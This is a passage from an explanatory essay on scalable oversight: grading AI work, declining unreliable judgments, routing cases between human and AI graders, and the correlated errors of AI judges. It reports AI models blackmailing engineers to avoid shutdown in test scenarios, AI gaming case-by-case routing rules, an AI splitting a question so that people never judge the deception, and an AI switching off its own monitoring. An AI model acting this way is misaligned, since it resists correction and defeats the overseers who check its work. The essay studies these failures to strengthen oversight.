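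An overseer may therefore do better to write answers than to grade them. If the shop owner works out the correct merged list for 50 pairs of small customer lists before the AI writes any scripts, later training can't change those answers. Training can still produce scripts that fail on other lists, so the 50 pairs need to cover the cases that matter. Writing answers also doesn't help with questions that are too hard for the owner to answer.

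### From easy questions to hard ones

The most thorough way to withhold unreliable grades is to grade only easy questions and rely on the AI to generalize what it learns to hard ones. The OpenAI team had this in mind from the start. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about their work, describes training a model on questions people can answer so that it generalizes the concept of "truth" to questions they can't.

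In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this on competition math problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained models on worked solutions from levels 1 to 3 only, then tested them on all five levels. Models that simply imitated the easy solutions did fairly well. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of the test problems on its first attempt, compared with 35.4% when it also trained on solutions from levels 4 and 5.

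Sun and colleagues got further by training a second model to evaluate solutions, partly by judging each step. They expected an evaluator trained on easy problems to remain useful on hard ones, including those with no known answer, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one. The evaluator can score many attempts at a problem, and the better-scored attempts then count for more in a vote. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%. The evaluator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0%, and they found that such training could beat both imitation and training on final answers, even when those methods used problems from all five levels.

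This approach probably suits math, because a hard problem often consists of more steps of a familiar kind. A mistake in algebra looks much the same at level 2 and level 5. But a hard legal question may depend on an exception that never comes up in an easy one.

Burns and colleagues had found less encouraging results in chess. They trained models on puzzles below a chosen difficulty rating, with cutoffs from 800 to 1,300, using the correct moves as labels. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as models with no such training, or slightly worse. Label errors can't explain this, since every label was correct.

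A chess teacher who can't solve puzzles rated above 1,500 would see the model improve on every puzzle they could mark, including some harder than any in the training set, and might reasonably expect the improvement to continue. It doesn't continue to the hardest puzzles, but only someone who could mark those would find out.

### Can anyone confirm the transfer?

Bowkis and colleagues make the general objection that an overseer who can't score an AI's work on a hard task can't measure whether training on an easier one carried over. Sun and colleagues could report success only because their hard problems came with answers.

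In safety research, the two tasks can also differ in kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of wanting an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Researchers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to grade. This might well teach the AI something about what drives models' behavior. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, an AI that predicts their results perfectly may have learned the wrong thing, and its score won't show that.

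They also argue that AI models' skill at writing is weak evidence that skill carries over from tasks with clear answers to tasks people judge badly. Progress on fuzzy tasks such as writing is a common reason for optimism, because it appears to be a side effect of training on tasks with clear answers. But people can judge writing fairly well, so developers could have trained on it directly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives evidence on how far one kind of training carries over. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons,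 the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much data, even though the AI in them never has to make the choice itself.

The two kinds of training looked equally good on the blackmail scenarios but differed on a separate, broader audit of the model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. They conclude that training close to a test is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

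These results are evidence against the view that training on easy tasks teaches only those tasks. People can judge conversational advice reasonably well, and what the model learned from giving it carried over to acting on its own. The results also suggest that an overseer who grades only easy questions should have the training examples explain why an answer is right. However, the evidence comes from one company's models and concerns ethical conduct more than factual accuracy.

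But the results support Bowkis and colleagues on the main point. Anthropic could tell which training carried over because it had a second test it could score. With the first test alone, its only reason to prefer the advice examples would have been that they needed less data. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict what will happen in new settings.

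Different models can generalize differently from the same training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. So even correct grades on every easy question don't determine what a model will do on hard ones.

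Bowkis and colleagues see two options: understand generalization well enough to predict it, which nobody can do yet, or get better at scoring the hard task, at least on a sample, for example with debate. They also suggest rehearsing the transfer with older models on finished research projects, because more projects have finished since those models' training data ended.

An overseer can do a smaller version of this by holding back some of the hardest questions they can grade, training the AI only on easier ones, and then testing it on the questions held back. If the AI fails them, the overseer has no reason to trust it on anything harder. Even if it passes, the chess results are a reason to trust it only on questions slightly harder than those the overseer can grade.

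## Can an overseer tell which questions are beyond it?

An overseer can withhold an unreliable grade only after recognizing it as unreliable, and people are not very good at this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), 420 people answered hard questions and stated how sure they were. For each question, Xu and colleagues took the most common answer and the average confidence of the people who gave it. That confidence had a Brier score of 0.253, where lower is better. Someone who claimed to be 50% sure of everything would have scored 0.25. Adjusting the ratings to match how often equally confident answers had been right on other questions improved the score to 0.222. People's confidence was therefore only slightly informative, and only after someone had checked it against the right answers.

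### How sure is sure enough?

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard rule for declining in 1970. A wrong answer has a cost, and declining has a smaller, fixed cost, a set-up that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes as widely studied. Let $p$ be the probability that the best available answer is right, $e$ the cost of an error and $d$ the cost of declining. Answering costs $(1-p)e$ on average, so it is better to decline when

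$$p < 1 - \frac{d}{e}.$$

If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, a grader should answer when the probability $p$ of being right is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the grader only needs to know whether $p$ is above this threshold, not its exact value. The grader should answer whether $p$ is 88% or 96%.

Suppose a wrong verdict on a script wastes five hours of the shop's time, and the programmer can settle any case in half an hour. Then $d/e$ is 0.1, and the owner should decline to judge any script they are less than 90% sure about.

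| Owner's confidence | Average cost of judging (hours) | Cost of passing it on (hours) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.15 | 0.5 | Judge |
| 92% | 0.40 | 0.5 | Judge |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.5 | Pass it on |
| 60% | 2.00 | 0.5 | Pass it on |

Judging all four costs 3.55 hours on average, passing all four on costs 2 hours, and following the rule costs 1.55.

Declining more cases has diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts from Chow's work. The grader is almost as likely to be wrong as right on the first cases it declines, so declining each one avoids about half an error on average. Once it is declining every case where its confidence is below 90%, it has to decline ten more cases to avoid one more error.

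Chow's rule treats the penalty for declining as fixed, but it depends on who gets the case. Suppose the owner is 80% sure about each of two scripts, a database script and a spreadsheet macro, so judging either one carries an expected loss of 1 hour. The programmer judges 98% of database scripts correctly but only 70% of spreadsheet macros. Handing over the database script takes half an hour and carries a 2% chance of losing five more, an expected loss of 0.6 hours, so the owner should hand it over. For the macro, the expected loss is 2 hours, so the owner should keep it. Learning to defer means training a model to make this comparison, usually from past cases with known answers. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard methods as handing whole cases to a person, typically with a trained "rejector" that picks which ones.

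Both approaches need the probabilities to be roughly right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, and that later researchers found the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. Training an AI can make them far off. When the owner has felt 97% sure of an ordinary script, it has worked 97 times in 100. If the AI learns to write scripts that feel the same to the owner but delete customers who share a name, the owner will still feel 97% sure and can approve every one while following Chow's rule correctly.

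### When someone picks the cases

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies what a learner can guarantee when an adversary chooses the cases. A learner that has to answer every case can guarantee nothing, because the adversary only has to find one error and repeat it. A confidence threshold doesn't help if the learner looks at each case separately, because the adversary can repeat an error that gets past the threshold.

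Their method works because the learner sees the whole batch of new cases, without the answers, before choosing which to decline.

1. Learn a rule from ordinary cases with correct answers.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with the first on all the ordinary cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Decline every new case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining cases until no such rule is left.

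When the search stops, the learned rule is not wrong on many of the remaining new cases. The true rule agrees with the learned one on all the ordinary cases, so if the two still disagreed on many of the remaining new cases, step 2 could have picked the true rule and the search would have continued. The search also never declines a case it learned from, so it will decline few new cases of the same ordinary kind.

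Suppose there are $n$ ordinary cases and $n$ new ones, and let $v$ measure how flexible the possible rules are (their VC dimension, the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way). With high probability, the share of new cases answered wrongly and the share of ordinary ones declined are each at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}\log_2 2n}.$$

For $v = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this is about 6%. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the learned rule and the whole procedure.

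It makes demanding assumptions, though. The correct answers must follow a fixed rule from a class that the learner knows beforehand. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases, no method can guarantee error and refusal rates much below 10%, the square root of 1%. There is also no useful limit on how many new cases the learner declines. If the AI's outputs look nothing like ordinary ones, the learner may decline them all.

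Nobody knows the VC dimension of a shop owner's judgment, so the owner can't use the formula. The owner can still review outputs together instead of one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues describe lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each scan might look normal to a system trained on earlier ones, but a dense cluster of similar scans is suspicious. Similarly, an owner who looks through 500 scripts at once may notice that 200 of them match names in a way that ordinary scripts rarely do, and decline to judge any of the 200.

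### Routing fact-checks between people and an AI

The two main experiments on routing between human and AI graders test an easier problem, because nobody trained an AI to get past the graders. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the first, in which people and an AI grader checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the Gemini models. For each sentence, the AI grader searched the web and gave its verdict 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, the sentence went to people.

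| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing by the AI's confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Routing beat either kind of grader alone because people, though worse than the AI overall, were better on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Some of the last row's gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

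Jain and colleagues also compared several kinds of help. When the AI was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they over-relied on it and did significantly worse than people working alone. Search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. By a later round, people had become much better at the task. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A routing rule therefore needs new measurements as the graders change.

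Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they report results on, which makes routing look slightly better than it is. The study also provides little evidence on whether people know when to decline, because routing was based only on the AI's confidence. Participants could answer "Can't confidently assess," but the instructions discouraged it and the scoring counted it as an error.

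### Why confidence missed the AI's mistakes

Xu and colleagues tried routing on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions, from graduate-level science to conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user, and tested the routing rules on 952 of them. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9%, and a majority vote of people on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is far too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

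On 8.9% of all the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so perfect routing could have reached about 77.8% accuracy. The same figures imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on roughly 28%. For every question worth sending to people, there were therefore about three on which a wrong human answer would have replaced a right one from the AI.

Low confidence was a poor way to find the useful 8.9%. It can show that the AI is likely to be wrong, but routing a question to people only helps if they are more likely to be right. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of the 122 test questions where its confidence was lowest, and the human majority was right on 35.2%. Questions that were hard for the AI were mostly hard for people too. Taking people's confidence into account made almost no difference.

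The AI's confidence didn't predict its errors on the conversations that might involve deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring that confidence, and all had an AUROC of around 50%, no better than guessing, though the best measure reached 81% on a mixed set of questions. Adjusting the confidence scores can correct an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but it can't help with one that is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. GPT-5-mini was confident and wrong about 40% of the time on transcripts of AI agents that might be carrying out hidden sabotage. If people had reviewed only the cases where it was unsure, they would have seen almost none of those mistakes.

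The participants were not experts, and all the results come from one small model. Specialists might have answered many more of the science questions correctly, which would raise the best possible result. But the AI's confidence would be no better a guide to which questions to send them.

### Deciding by type of question

The mistakes did follow a pattern, which varied with the kind of question. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as steering the user toward revealing a researcher's email address, but they missed technical threats that it caught, such as links disguised as learning material. In a set of search questions, all 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single lookup. An overseer could sort questions by these patterns before seeing any answer. However,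 Xu and colleagues found the patterns by reading the results and have not tested them as a rule for assigning questions.

Tan and colleagues compared fixed and case-by-case rules using reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and each rule chose three aspects on which to add a human score. The aim was to predict the average rating the paper's reviewers gave it. The best rule chose the same three aspects for every paper, and its average error was within 0.013 of the error with human scores on all ten. In a simulation where the cases fell into distinct groups, choosing separately for each case worked better.

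A human score was useful where it varied in ways the AI's score didn't track and that variation affected the final rating. A large gap between the two scores was not enough, because a person can add little when an AI scores every paper too high but ranks them as people do. Tan and colleagues used another AI to extract the human scores from written reviews, so the same rule would probably work less well with scores collected directly.

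A fixed rule is wasteful when cases of one type differ a lot. If every script that deletes records goes to the programmer, the programmer will spend hours on scripts that are obviously fine.

### Can the AI choose its own grader?

The main argument for accepting that waste is that an AI can game a case-by-case rule. Suppose the owner judges scripts that look tidy and sends untidy ones to the programmer, who catches every fault. Of 100 scripts, 20 are faulty, and half of those are tidy. The owner approves the 10 tidy ones and the programmer rejects the other 10, so the false positive rate, the share of faulty scripts that are approved, is 50%. Training then rewards faults in tidy scripts and penalizes faults in untidy ones. As more of the remaining faulty scripts become tidy, the rate climbs toward 100%, even though neither grader has become worse.

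The evidence for this is indirect because neither routing study trained an AI against its routing rule. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the AI's arguments more consistent and the graders more approving, so an AI can at least learn to change how sure a grader feels.

An AI can also keep people out of a judgment without any such training. In another part of Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and sent people the rest. In one conversation about gardening, the assistant was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this case into ten questions about topics like weeds and ground cover, none of them about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The final answers to all 17 deception questions in that test were wrong.

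A rule based on types is harder to game, but the AI may have some control over the type too. A programming agent could put a delete command in a script that was only supposed to print a list. So the type should come from the request, or from a mechanical check for such commands, and never from the AI's description of its work. A fixed rule also doesn't address blind spots within the types the owner continues to judge.

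However, an AI can't game every case-by-case rule. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the adversary controls everything about the new cases and knows the procedure, yet the error rate stays low. The learner decides what to decline only after the adversary has committed to the whole batch. An AI also can't control which cases a random spot check picks. The argument about gaming does apply to rules that depend on the impression a single answer makes, such as most people's sense that a question is beyond them.

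The owner can still use that sense, as long as they use it only to decline additional cases. They would first decide by type which scripts to decline, then also decline any script of a permitted type that puzzles them. If the AI learns never to puzzle them, they approve no more than they would have if they had decided by type alone.

During training, the AI is penalized when the overseer rejects its script, but neither rewarded nor penalized when the overseer declines to judge it. An AI that can't write a working script therefore does better if its faulty one is too confusing to judge. Sending confusing scripts to the programmer and using the programmer's verdict as the reward removes that advantage.

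### Ruling an answer out

A specialist who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out one of the options. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can tell that it isn't a heart disease. The paper shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from verdicts like this.

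Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If the AI's answer is wrong, it is one of $K-1$ wrong options, so a randomly chosen "no" hits it with probability $1/(K-1)$. Let $s$ be the share of "no" cases in which the AI had avoided the eliminated option. The estimate of the AI's accuracy is

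$$\hat A = (K-1)s - (K-2).$$

With four options, an AI that avoids the eliminated one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

These verdicts contain less information than full answers, so the evaluator needs more of them. To be as precise as a given number of full answers takes

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many, where $A$ is the AI's true accuracy. In this example the factor is 3.9. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it is 71. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they had an AI assign Japanese companies to 16 industries and got very noisy estimates.

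The method assumes that specialists are reliable about their own fields, that the fields don't overlap, and that the specialist is chosen at random. Random choice also prevents the AI from steering the question to someone who won't notice its mistake. Yin and colleagues tested the method without specialists, using verdicts generated from known answers. They also used such verdicts to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat standard ones. Open-ended work is harder to divide, though they suggest that engineers looking for a bug could each confirm that it isn't in their own component.

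### Guarantees for deferral

Statistical methods can set the threshold for declining so that errors stay below a chosen rate. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (May 2026) applies one to AI judges that pass cases to stronger judges when unsure. The user picks a target, such as agreeing with people on 85% of the cases the judges decide, and the method sets thresholds using a sample of cases with human verdicts. The paper compares this with a judge that decides every case where its unadjusted confidence is at least 85%. On two of the four datasets, that judge missed the target in every run.

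Such a guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the sample, so it can fail once an AI has trained against the judges. It also covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers a similar guarantee, warns readers not to treat it as a certificate of correctness.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also from May, avoid the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Several weaker overseers score each action an AI proposes, along with a safe default such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. A caution level $\lambda$ multiplies the penalties and changes after every action:

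$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises the caution level as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. At a high enough level the AI always takes the default. If getting from the starting level to that point takes $m$ steps of size $\eta$, the average rate of harm over $T$ actions is at most

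$$\alpha + \frac{m+1}{T}.$$

For $m = 10$, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The method needs a default that never does harm and someone who notices harm when it happens. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and some noise in observing harm weaken the guarantee only slightly. Unnoticed faults are a bigger problem because they count as harmless and so lower the caution level. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It controls a long-run rate and becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

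### Three questions from start to finish

Suppose the AI has written another script to merge customer lists, and the owner wants to know whether it works. Because the job involves deleting records, a rule made in advance requires the owner to reject the script if it fails any of the programmer's tests, however good it looks. This one passes. The programmer has also reviewed a random 100 of the scripts that passed and found 8 faulty. If a fault loses five hours, running an unreviewed script loses 0.4 hours on average. A review takes half an hour, so the owner runs the script without one. That is a close call, since reviews become worthwhile at a fault rate of 10%, and a larger sample would be useful. If the script handled tax records and a fault would lose 40 hours, the average loss would be 3.2 hours and the owner would send the script to the programmer.

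In training, scripts that fail a test get no reward, and scripts the programmer reviewed are rewarded according to the programmer's verdict. The rest get a neutral value, so a script with a fault that the tests miss is rewarded only if the programmer reviews it and misses the fault too. The programmer reviews a new sample after each round of training, because the 8% applies only to the version of the AI that wrote those 100 scripts.

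The next question is whether the shop can leave its delivery contract without paying a fee. The AI says the shop can and quotes a clause. The owner hasn't read the contract, which is a hidden-information gap, so they look for the clause. If it isn't there, they can reject the answer. Finding it doesn't confirm the answer, though, because another clause may override it and the owner lacks the legal skill to recognize that.

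The owner's lawyer has checked 40 earlier answers of this type in which the quotation was real, and 6 (15%) were wrong. The fee is $5,000, so relying on the answer would cost $750 on average. The lawyer charges $300, so the owner asks the lawyer. If the fee were $1,000, the average loss would be $150, and the owner could reasonably rely on the AI. The owner doesn't consider how convincing the AI's explanation sounds.

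Finally, suppose an AI company has one of its models assess whether a new system is safe to release, and a manager has to accept or reject the assessment. Too few comparable releases are on record to give a useful error rate, and a rule that learns from harm would have nothing to learn from until a disaster happened. Specialists can still find grounds to reject the assessment. For example, a security engineer might find that the new system can switch off its own monitoring, which would be enough by itself.

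Even if the specialists find nothing, the manager can't approve it, because there may be a danger that none of them would recognize. The manager records that there is no verdict and passes the case to whoever can delay the release, and the system stays unreleased meanwhile. The model that wrote the assessment gets no reward for concluding that the system is safe. If a specialist finds a flaw in the model's reasoning and a colleague confirms it, the flaw can count against the model in training.

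## What does declining cost, and when is a weak judgment still worth having?

A manager can decline to judge a release because the system then stays unreleased. Most questions have no such safe default. If the shop owner declines to judge whether a script handles customer data safely, the shop still runs the script. The owner has only given up their influence over the outcome, and that can do more harm than judging poorly.

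### What settles an ungraded question

Suppose the AI's merging scripts make a temporary copy of the customer list, and 40% of them delete it afterward. The owner grades whether the merged list is right but declines to judge what happens to the copy. Deleting the copy adds a step that sometimes goes wrong, so the owner approves 85% of the scripts that delete it and 90% of the others. If each kind of script becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, the share that delete the copy falls from 40% to 18% after 20 rounds of training. The grades on the merged list therefore train the AI to leave customer data behind more often, even though the owner never judged that behavior.

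Now suppose the owner guesses. They approve 60% of the scripts that delete the copy and 50% of those that don't, their errors are random, and a script needs both approvals to earn a reward. Scripts that delete the copy then earn a reward 51% of the time, and the others 45%. After 20 rounds, 89% of the scripts delete the copy. If the owner had declined to judge because their guesses were so poor, they would have lost this improvement.

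This works only because the errors are random. An owner who approved any script that prints "temporary files deleted" would mostly be rewarding scripts for printing the message, whether or not the files were deleted.

Declining to judge one kind of work can also concentrate faults there. Suppose a fifth of an AI's experiments and a fifth of its strategy memos are bad, and its overseers grade only the experiments. Training removes the bad experiments but not the bad memos, so the memos soon contain all the remaining faults. An AI or research team that can choose how to present a doubtful idea also has a reason to put it in an ungraded memo.

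Overseers can't avoid this by dropping the memos, because some questions need an answer whether or not anyone can grade it well. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do conceptual alignment research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for, even though people have a weak record of evaluating it.

### Cautious defaults

When someone has to act, declining means choosing a default. The approval rule from earlier counts an unused output as zero, but leaving an output unused can do harm too. If that harm is $w$, the gain from a right approval $b$ and the loss from a wrong one $c$, approving is better than declining when the share of approved outputs that are right exceeds

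$$\frac{c - w}{b + c}.$$

Suppose a working script saves the shop an hour and a faulty one loses it five. The owner then needs 83% of the approved scripts to work just to break even. If the script repairs a broken order form, and leaving the form broken means two hours of phone calls, only 50% need to work. Doing nothing is then a poor default because it also loses time, so the owner should accept a weaker verdict.

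For a dangerous release, the harm from waiting makes much less difference. In the earlier example, where the disaster was 10,000 times as large as the benefit, the bar for release was 99.99%. Even if the delay did 100 times as much harm as a safe release does good, the bar would still be about 99%. So a developer whose overseers can't judge a system should not release it, and should adopt that rule before anyone knows which system it will delay.

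The default also changes developers' incentives. If a system can be released without a verdict, its developer gains by submitting a safety case that nobody can follow. Requiring a verdict before release instead gives the developer a reason to find evidence that specialists can check.

A cautious default still has drawbacks, and it works only while people keep to it. Carlsmith doubts that the world could achieve a great deal of restraint, such as a sustained global pause. A developer that waits should therefore use the time to make the question easier to judge, because waiting alone won't do that.

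### Fewer and more expensive grades

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that many questions seem impossible to judge only because the overseer has three minutes for each. An AI may take a great many actions, any one of which people would understand if they spent long enough on it. Overseers then have to decide how much labor to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem they can catch. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one usually discussed, in which nobody could ever understand the AI's actions.

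A commenter on the post gives the example of an AI that adds a feature to a program. A reviewer can read the code and its tests, look up what the feature was supposed to do, and go through the record of how the AI worked. Shlegeris adds that the reviewer doesn't need to know the best way to write the feature, only how good this version is.

Suppose the shop has 500 hours to spend on grading. That is enough for 10,000 grades at three minutes each or 250 reviews at two hours each. Whether 250 are enough depends on how much a model learns from each label. Shlegeris thinks people neglect the possibility that more capable models will learn more from each one, in which case developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. On this view, the shop would decline to judge 9,750 scripts so that it can judge 250 properly. It should pick the 250 at random so that the AI can't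 predict which scripts will get a review.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that overseeing just one would use up an AI project's whole budget. But he thinks much of the risk comes from early, highly consequential systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a review at the normal budget would miss a dangerous action by such a system, but implausible that a review using the project's whole budget would miss it.

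Extra time helps when the overseer's errors come from lack of time, as with the long stories in QuALITY. It helps much less when the overseer doesn't know enough to recognize an error, as happened with Recchia and colleagues' participants on law and medicine. More money can still help, but it has to pay for a surgeon or a lawyer rather than more of the same person's time.

An overseer can find out which case applies by having graders judge the same expert-marked sample under several time limits, such as three minutes, 20 minutes and two hours. If the false positive rate levels off while it is still too high, more time won't fix it. Shlegeris would like to see research of this kind, especially on checking code for deliberately hidden flaws.

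Spending more also doesn't always get judgments faster. Shlegeris distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late. An AI agent that has to wait for a two-hour review before every risky action gets much less done, and training that uses the model's latest outputs works worse when the labels are delayed.

### What averaging removes

The shop could also spend those two hours on 41 quick looks by different people and take a vote. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, nearly as good as a careful review. But voting won't catch a fault that all 41 people miss, such as one that arises when two customers share a name.

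Scores make the difference easy to see. Suppose people grade scripts from 0 to 100. Each person's score is off by a random amount, typically 20 points, and everyone also adds 10 points because the code looks tidy. The average of $k$ people's scores has a mean squared error of

$$10^2 + \frac{20^2}{k}.$$

| Number of graders | Random error left in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
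| 1 | 20 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 10.2 |

The first 25 graders halve the total error. The next 75 remove about half a point, and no number of graders will get the error below 10 points. The average looks more trustworthy as it gets more precise, but most of the remaining error is shared by all the graders.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much AI judges' errors overlap, using nine judges and 1,000 questions. All nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If the average correlation between judges' errors is $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth about

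$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation here was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand judges like these would be worth fewer than 2.6.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 AI judges with many people's answers to the same questions about language. The panel predicted the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. The researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above four. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with less accurate ones that made different mistakes worked better, making the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate.

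A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Biases cancel when they point in opposite directions. *CoEval* (2026) used a panel in which some AI judges favored long answers and others penalized them, and averaging their scores removed 93% of the typical judge's length bias. It takes luck to get biases that offset each other this well. When *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined three judges built on different models, average bias fell by only 35 to 37%. Using judges from different companies may not help much either, since *Agreement Overstates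 Evidence* (2026) found their errors about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If several judges accept both a statement and its opposite, each of them has made at least one mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these shared contradictions to calculate a minimum for shared error. But judges who are wrong in a consistent way don't contradict themselves, so shared error can be high even when the count is low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging also can't expose an error that every judge endorses.

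### When a weak verdict is worth having

A verdict helps someone decide whether to act only if it could change the decision. Suppose 70 of 100 scripts are right, and the earlier grader approves 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The owner can run all the scripts, only those the grader approves, or none. The table shows the hours gained or lost under each option if each working script saves an hour.

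| Cost of running a faulty script | Run all | Run approved scripts | Run none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | +55 | +51 | 0 |
| 2 hours | +10 | +15 | 0 |
| 5 hours | −80 | −57 | 0 |

The grader's verdicts help only in the middle row, or more exactly when a fault wastes between about 1.2 and 2.6 hours. The owner should run every script if a fault wastes less time than that, and none if it wastes more. A better grader, who approves only 20% of wrong scripts, helps when a fault wastes between about 0.3 and 10.5 hours.

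When mistakes are easy to fix, a weak verdict is more often harmless than useful. The owner can often make mistakes easier to fix. If the shop runs scripts on a copy of the customer list and keeps the original, a five-hour repair may become a half-hour rerun, and the mistakes the grader misses hardly matter. Working on a copy may be easier than training the grader.

A verdict too weak to act on can still work as a measurement. Suppose the owner approves 90% of right scripts and 60% of wrong ones. If $A$ is the share of all scripts that the owner approves, the share that are right is

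$$\frac{A - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.6}.$$

When approvals fall from 81% to 75%, the share of working scripts has fallen from 70% to 50%. The owner can't tell which scripts are faulty, but with 1,000 scripts a month, the drop in approvals is too large to be chance. A constant bias matters little here because the owner is comparing approval rates over time.

This stops working if the AI trains on the owner's approvals, because the 60% could then rise. An overseer who wants a weak judgment to stay informative should therefore keep it out of the reward. The overseer should also be wary of using it too often to choose between trained models, since repeated selection is a slower form of training.

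The bias can also differ between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. The judges underrate more accurate ones. If a company uses such a judge to compare an old model with a much better new one, the judge will understate the improvement.

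### How arXiv and STOC ration their judgment

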